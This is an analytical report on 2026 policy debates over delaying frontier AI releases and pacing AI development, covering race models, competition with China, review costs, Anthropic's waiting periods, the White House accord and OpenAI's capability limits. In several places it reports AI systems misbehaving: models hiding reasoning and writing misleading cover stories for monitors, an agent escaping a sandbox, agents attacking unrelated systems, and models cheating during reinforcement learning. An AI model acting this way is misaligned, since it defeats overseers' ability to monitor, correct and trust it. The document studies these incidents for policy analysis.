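| Careful team at 0.9, rival adjusts to 0.75 | 36% | 33% | 20% |
| Both teams at 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 10% |

If the rival doesn't react, the careful team gives up most of its chance of winning and barely makes the world safer, which is the objection developers usually make. But if the rival sees the restraint and believes it, the rival can win with less risk, so its best choice is to become safer too. The careful team then wins less often than before but is still better off.

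A common rule works best because neither team falls behind the other. But it needs enforcement, since a team that secretly dropped from 0.9 to 0.75 would raise its chance of winning with a safe AI from 45% to 48% while doubling the risk of disaster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race for a single prize with no fixed schedule, in which three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The period studied runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profits, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance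 of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

The 75% starting risk is an assumption in Gan's scenario, not a measurement. When Gan assumed 25% instead, the common rule reduced the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning the market depends only on the differences between the labs' arrival dates, so a review that delays every lab equally changes nobody's chances. If one of three evenly matched labs arrives a month late, its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 32%. If it arrives a year late, its chance falls to 17%. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of this effect to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed. They still suggest that a review of a few weeks would hurt a company that waits alone much less than an open-ended pause would.

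Companies may hold back even without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome they found among strategies based on the current situation. At intermediate risk the firms may race or pace themselves, and at high risk only pacing is stable. But pacing requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reports a similar result for high risks. Firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and when they can't monitor each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

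Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect. In their two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know how capable they are. The results differ because their teams choose once and can't react. Real developers release models every few weeks and react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better. That result supports reviews that let each company confirm that the others are waiting too.

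*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioral evidence as well. People playing a race game based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The players weren't running companies, but their behavior matches the clauses about rivals in several developers' safety frameworks.

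Anthropic's experience is less alarming. Its best public model, Fable, was offline for 19 days in June. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue nevertheless rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. This is an imperfect test, because officials also held back OpenAI's new model for part of that time. Still, Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay in November.

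So the claim is well supported for long waits but only weakly for short ones. It is also a better argument for a rule that covers every developer than for no rule. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2020) caution that penalties in their race model could slow unsafe developers but could also reduce innovation through over-regulation. Rewards for safe behavior avoided that problem in the model. A regulator might, for example, review models sooner if their developers have good safety records.

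### The race with China

An American rule can bind all American developers but not Chinese ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is hard to use beyond its borders. Sacks warned in June that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In August he called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices known for their long lines. He predicted "long queues" and said the agency would handicap the US against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

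The queues are a real danger if the agency is too small. In the earlier example of five developers and one reviewer with half the necessary capacity, a model could wait almost a year, longer than the typical American lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14. In 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and a Tom's Hardware article, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, reported a shorter estimate from Mozilla.

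The gap also depends on the ability in question. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and presented it as comparable to the best American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that a preliminary American and British government assessment gave Kimi K3 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. CAISI cautioned, however, that it had estimated Kimi K3's overall ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

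A 30-day review would shorten a lead of four to eight months by one month. It would shorten the lead only once, because a fixed wait doesn't make releases less frequent as long as labs keep training models during reviews and reviewers keep up with submissions. During the review, the lab's engineers can use the new model to build its successor, unless another rule restricts internal use.

Releasing a model later may also slow its imitators. Some of China's progress may depend on distilling American models after their launch. If so, a one-month delay would shorten the American lead by less than a month, although nobody has measured how much less.

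Sacks was partly wrong that China accepts no such constraints. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which covers most public chatbots. In practice, officials have cleared such services before they open to the public. Baidu, for instance, unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, after the rules took effect.

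It is harder to establish how long this takes. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give a company ten working days after starting a service to file its algorithm, and give officials 30 working days to register a complete filing. But the 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment, so a company can't tell from the rules how long it will wait. Ernie Bot's five-month wait is also a poor guide, because regulators were still writing the measures for most of that time.

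A Chinese standards committee's 2024 Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service call for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These rules come close to a completion gate with published pass marks. But the questions mainly concern forbidden content, discrimination and similar problems, and don't measure how well a model can hack. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

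Chinese developers have therefore stayed within months of the frontier while facing a check before launch. This weakens the idea that any such check would ruin a country's AI industry, but it doesn't show that an American review for dangerous capabilities would burden developers as little, since those tests are newer and harder to interpret.

A government worried about its lead can also protect it in other ways. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that these controls would largely determine whether the United States stayed ahead. If tighter controls slowed Chinese developers by an extra month, they would offset the delay from a 30-day review. Their effect is uncertain too, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, make their own or learn to use fewer.

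By September, Sacks himself was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought they should. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline the industry. Under liability, companies can choose their launch dates without waiting in a queue for approval. But liability works much better for faulty products than for catastrophes whose damages no company could pay.

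### Small and open-weight developers

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture doesn't depend on competition with China. Some of a review's costs are the same for developers of any size. If preparing for one costs $2 million, that is 2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $100 million and about 0.003% for one that makes $65 billion. Sacks added in a later episode of the podcast that an industry body modeled on FINRA would in effect be a government agency that approves releases and protects established firms, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

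Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to back proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, usually by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kahn agreed with Amodei and compared AI to restaurants, saying that big chains cope with food-safety rules more easily, yet San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants. The comparison somewhat understates the risk to competition, since opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars of computing power. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one would matter much more than losing one restaurant.

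The best evidence for the capture argument is the White House's unpublished review framework, which few small or open-source developers have seen. Stan reported that the coalition asking for its publication, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that this secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. A small company can't prepare for a test whose rules it hasn't seen, or tell investors how long its launch may take. But the unfairness comes from hiding the procedure, so the White House could remove it by publishing the framework.

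Exempting small companies creates a different problem, because it may also exempt open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the states' revenue threshold. Computing thresholds can miss such models too. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released in November 2025, used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold and under a twentieth of the American ones.

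For now the danger may be limited, because these models trail the frontier. Simon Mattias Koser, a startup founder whom R&D World interviewed in June, said small models couldn't yet find security flaws on their own, but would need to be covered if that changed. A capability threshold would handle this better than one based on revenue. Most small developers would never reach it, and a regulator could pay to review any that did.

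A completion gate makes the most sense for open-weight models, but it can also cost their developers the most. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can earn money from a limited release while testers finish. An open-weight developer can do something similar by offering the model as an online service first and publishing the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot posted the weights 11 days after launch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and by then the American and British governments had already published their first assessment. The governments had no power to stop Moonshot, but a rule could use the same sequence by letting developers open the service and requiring them to withhold the weights until the tests are done.

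Such a rule would work less well for foreign open-weight models. The United States could stop American companies from selling access to an unreviewed Chinese model, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading the weights. If it delayed only American open-weight models, some users would switch to unreviewed Chinese ones. That is a good reason to keep reviews of open-weight models quick and limited to dangerous models.

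The evidence therefore supports complaints about secret rules and about costs that are the same for companies of any size. It doesn't show that reviews in general protect big companies, and under the proposals with thresholds, large developers would do most of the waiting.

### What users lose by waiting

In June, Dean Ball, whose draft federal statute rejected licensing, made the financial case against delaying releases. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that labs recover much of a model's enormous training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay uses up part of that period. He added that companies are building data centers to serve customers worldwide, and wouldn't build them to serve only a hundred firms chosen by the government.

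How much of its lead a developer would lose to a mandatory wait depends on who else has to wait. If a rule delays every frontier model by 30 days, the period when a developer's model is ahead starts and ends 30 days later. That period gets shorter only if competitors outside the rule can release without waiting. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average. If open models were exempt, a 30-day wait would cut a closed model's head start after release from about four months to three.

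If a safety review delayed a release, customers could switch to a competitor's model, so the delay would hurt them less and the developer more. DeepSeek charged about $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. But when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with a cheaper American model, GPT-5.4 mini, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

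There are few good estimates of how much delays would harm users. Gan's model does not include this harm. The British government began studying its own exposure after the June restrictions on Fable. Kahn reported worries that even brief delays could hurt productivity and leave companies more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks, but gave no figure.

A rough calculation shows what such an estimate would need. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion comes to about $178 million a day. Suppose its customers get value worth twice what they pay, and a new model would be worth 10% more to them than the old one, which they keep using during the review. Waiting then costs them about $36 million a day, or $1.1 billion over 30 days. The review would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a $50 billion catastrophe by more than about 2.1 percentage points, or that of a $1 trillion catastrophe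 by more than about 0.1 points.

Both assumptions about value are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to them. A minor update might add 1%, which would bring the cost down to about $107 million. A model that found a treatment for a common disease could be worth far more than users would pay in subscriptions, and some patients would die during the review, a problem drug regulators also face.

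The loss is also limited to the benefits a model would have delivered in those weeks. Amodei conceded in his August post that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

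## July to December 2026: From delaying release to delaying AI development

A review that delays a model's release doesn't have to delay the developer's use of it. While the public waits 30 days, the company's engineers can have the new model write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a license to release could come too late for this reason. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies took up the argument, and the debate widened from when the public should get a model to how fast companies should build the next one. Supporters use the term *pacing* for developers deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

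### Models at work before release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that unreleased models had carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered either case.

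The larger worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation even faster. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that speed, a developer would make almost six months of progress at the old pace in the three months between its reports to California on its internal use. Models still can't build their successors without people, but Amodei thinks they could "in the near future".

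Delaying a model's release still helps a great deal against misuse by criminals. It helps much less if the model itself misbehaves, if someone steals the weights, or if the company's researchers stop understanding how their models are training the next one.

Mills reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

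The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the staff. But neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides.

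That reply matters because some people at the companies favor keeping future frontier models for internal use only and letting outsiders benefit through products built with them. A company that did this would never break a rule against premature release, but it could still use a model it couldn't control to build a stronger one.

### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

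The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a more modest request than that of the 2023 pause letter, which called on labs to stop training at once, with no agreed way to check that anyone had. The 2026 signatories wanted the means to slow down later, in case the world needed "the option to buy time". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a personal comment that companies couldn't slow down on their own because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

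The state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, who had spent two years writing rules about release and disclosure, went further on September 3. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they didn't want the framework to replace legislation.

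Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because of the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he gave no calculation for this forecast. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to them.

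He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Parekh (2026) recalls in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella backed the call within hours, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented and officials in Washington dismissed the call as a hoax. Yet on September 29 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

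Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control to which the companies agreed:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

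Unlike most of the rules about release, the accord covers training, but none of the four layers makes a company wait. If the outside auditor finds in the middle of a training run that the monitoring has failed, the board committee should see that someone repairs it, but the company hasn't promised to stop training until then. The accord also sets no level of capability at which a company must hold back. It creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

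Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal teams and boards help only if executives act on their warnings, and the accord has no penalty for executives who fail to do so.

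### What the wait of 60 to 90 days would hold back

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh's summary, they would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government testers or licensed private ones could block both releases and training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and a company couldn't train or deploy a model beyond certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. In June, Anthropic had offered governments a list of options for blocking releases, and Amodei was now asking for power over training as well.

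The remaining element was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. When a company had trained a significantly more capable frontier model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve later ones. The waiting period would not delay the model's public release, so it differed from Trump's 30-day window in more than length.

Suppose a company finishes training such a model on March 1. Under a 60-day wait, its researchers couldn't use the model to develop a successor until April 30. The company could still sell the model to the public on March 2, unless a tester blocked the sale under another part of the law. A rival could then buy access and use the model for its own research, so the rule would have to apply to every frontier company, no matter which one built the model.

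Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. A simple calculation shows what he means. Assume that the speed of AI progress depends only on the best model researchers may use, and that without a wait, AI ability would double every T days. If each new model has to wait d days, researchers always work with one that is d days behind. The doubling time then becomes T′, where:

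T′ = T × 2^(d/T′)

If AI ability would otherwise double every 180 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 218 days, an increase of a fifth. If it would double every 30 days, the same wait lengthens the doubling time to 60 days, halving the pace. A 14-day wait lengthens a 180-day doubling time to about 189 days and a 30-day doubling time to about 39. A wait therefore has the largest proportional effect when progress is fastest, which is when people would most want to slow it. The real effect would probably be smaller, because human ideas and additional computing power also drive progress.

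Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a much more detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

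In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year in this model would take a wait of almost six months. The figures depend on one model of AI progress, but it is hard to dispute the reason behind them, which is that a company with a good AI model already loses little by leaving a slightly better one unused for two months.

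### What Anthropic did, and what an outsider could check

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step, and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

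The Straits Times linked the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. That is probably part of the reason, but a company can also ask for a long wait that binds everyone and accept only a short one when it waits alone, without contradicting itself.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. That date is for the start of pretraining, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, could be read as announcing a January launch. The company said no incident had caused the delay and that it wanted the time mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved, and had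 found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is unclear how much outsiders can confirm.

| Step | What it holds back | Until when | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days after training | Depends on the evaluators inside the company |
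| Anthropic's own wait | The same kind of research with its new frontier models | 14 days after training | Little without access to internal records |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest | Little, since the original schedule was private |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its safeguards against misuse have improved | Whether the model is on sale, but not whether the safeguards are good enough |
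| OpenAI's proposal | Progress past an agreed level of capability | When developers have shown adequate safeguards | Not settled |

To check whether a company observed the 14-day wait, someone would need to know when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier, and what employees used it for. Employees' use can be hard to classify. An engineer who asks the new model to find a flaw in the company's training software might be doing security work, but fixing the flaw may also speed up training of the next model.

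The six-week delay is also hard to check, because nobody outside Anthropic saw a promise to start in November, so there is no public date to compare with the actual one. The delay covers only pretraining, so Anthropic could have used the idle computers to improve existing models in other ways. Moving senior staff off capability work is some evidence that it didn't intend to. The count of 18,000 issues doesn't show how serious they were.

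Anthropic's best answer is its October agreement to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pacing. Evaluators who can read internal records and talk to staff could catch a clear violation of the 14-day rule, but the public would benefit only if METR were also free to report it. In its earlier work with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval before publishing.

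Parekh notes that Amodei presented the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end the 14-day wait without breaking a promise, which was not true of its original pledge to pause.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30 that they would rather give up on superintelligence than let it take away humanity's "control over its own future". In *People must remain in control of the future*, they still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal is a completion gate for AI development, with no set number of days.

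*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI also said that in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to labs that didn't.

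They did suggest how to measure progress. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed comparing models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and had published OpenAI's own results. The test gives a model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

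perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as a random guess among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers call the exponent in the formula the model's *loss*.

A limit based on this measure could apply at the end of pretraining, before a model becomes a useful assistant or researcher. The measure also captures improvements in training methods, which a threshold based on computing power misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considered it a natural measure to track and build limits around.

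Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. It greatly improves a model's coding and scientific reasoning, but pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains. OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit set at GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in between.

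Labs that had reached the limit would then put their effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit didn't cover. That could make models less safe as well as more capable, since models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning when cheating earns a reward.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, such a limit could at most roughly halve their pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if a limit led labs to concentrate on other ways of improving their models.

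Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another treats it as a single token with a probability of 1/16. Both models predict the word equally well, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Measuring per character would fix this, though companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

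These problems would make a rule based on perplexity alone unworkable, but Kaplan proposes that labs base their limits on loss "and other measurements". For example, a developer might have to stay within a perplexity limit and also score below a set level on tests of automated research. That would partly address the problems, but it would bring back tests that models may recognize.

### Too weak, too convenient or impossible to enforce

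Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He had a point in early December, because the plan's limit had no number and so couldn't stop a training run. The principle would still be strict if labs agreed on a first number for the limit and on what counts as adequate monitoring.

Mowshowitz's deeper complaint about Anthropic concerned Amodei's hope that a leading company with good safety practices will pull its rivals up to the same standard. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that this strategy also makes everyone race toward superintelligence, and that the safety standard they are racing toward is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but defends the strategy by citing the times Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its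 lead. He rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. The company had earlier proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. The six-week delay and the release pause are evidence against his view, since both can cost Anthropic money, but they don't show that it would hold back for a year.

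Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits some of these plans better than others. If companies kept their strongest models to themselves, they alone would have the best tools for research and business, and nobody could compete by building on those models. A wait before internal research instead holds back the leader while companies further behind catch up. Agreements among rivals are more suspect, because competition law exists partly to stop companies from jointly holding back better products. That may be why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

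He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow that law. Neither helps Anthropic, and an established company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask for the opposite.

Enforcement is the hardest problem, particularly abroad. Amodei's answer on China relies on export controls and an American lead that he thinks is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The White House and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither government could use it to check whether a lab has slowed its research.

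A U.S. law could put evaluators inside every frontier company and let officials block a training run. Until Congress passes one, each company has to decide whether to hold back without knowing what its rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found cheating most attractive in that situation. Evaluators working inside several companies at once could help by confirming to each company that the others were waiting, without revealing how their models work.
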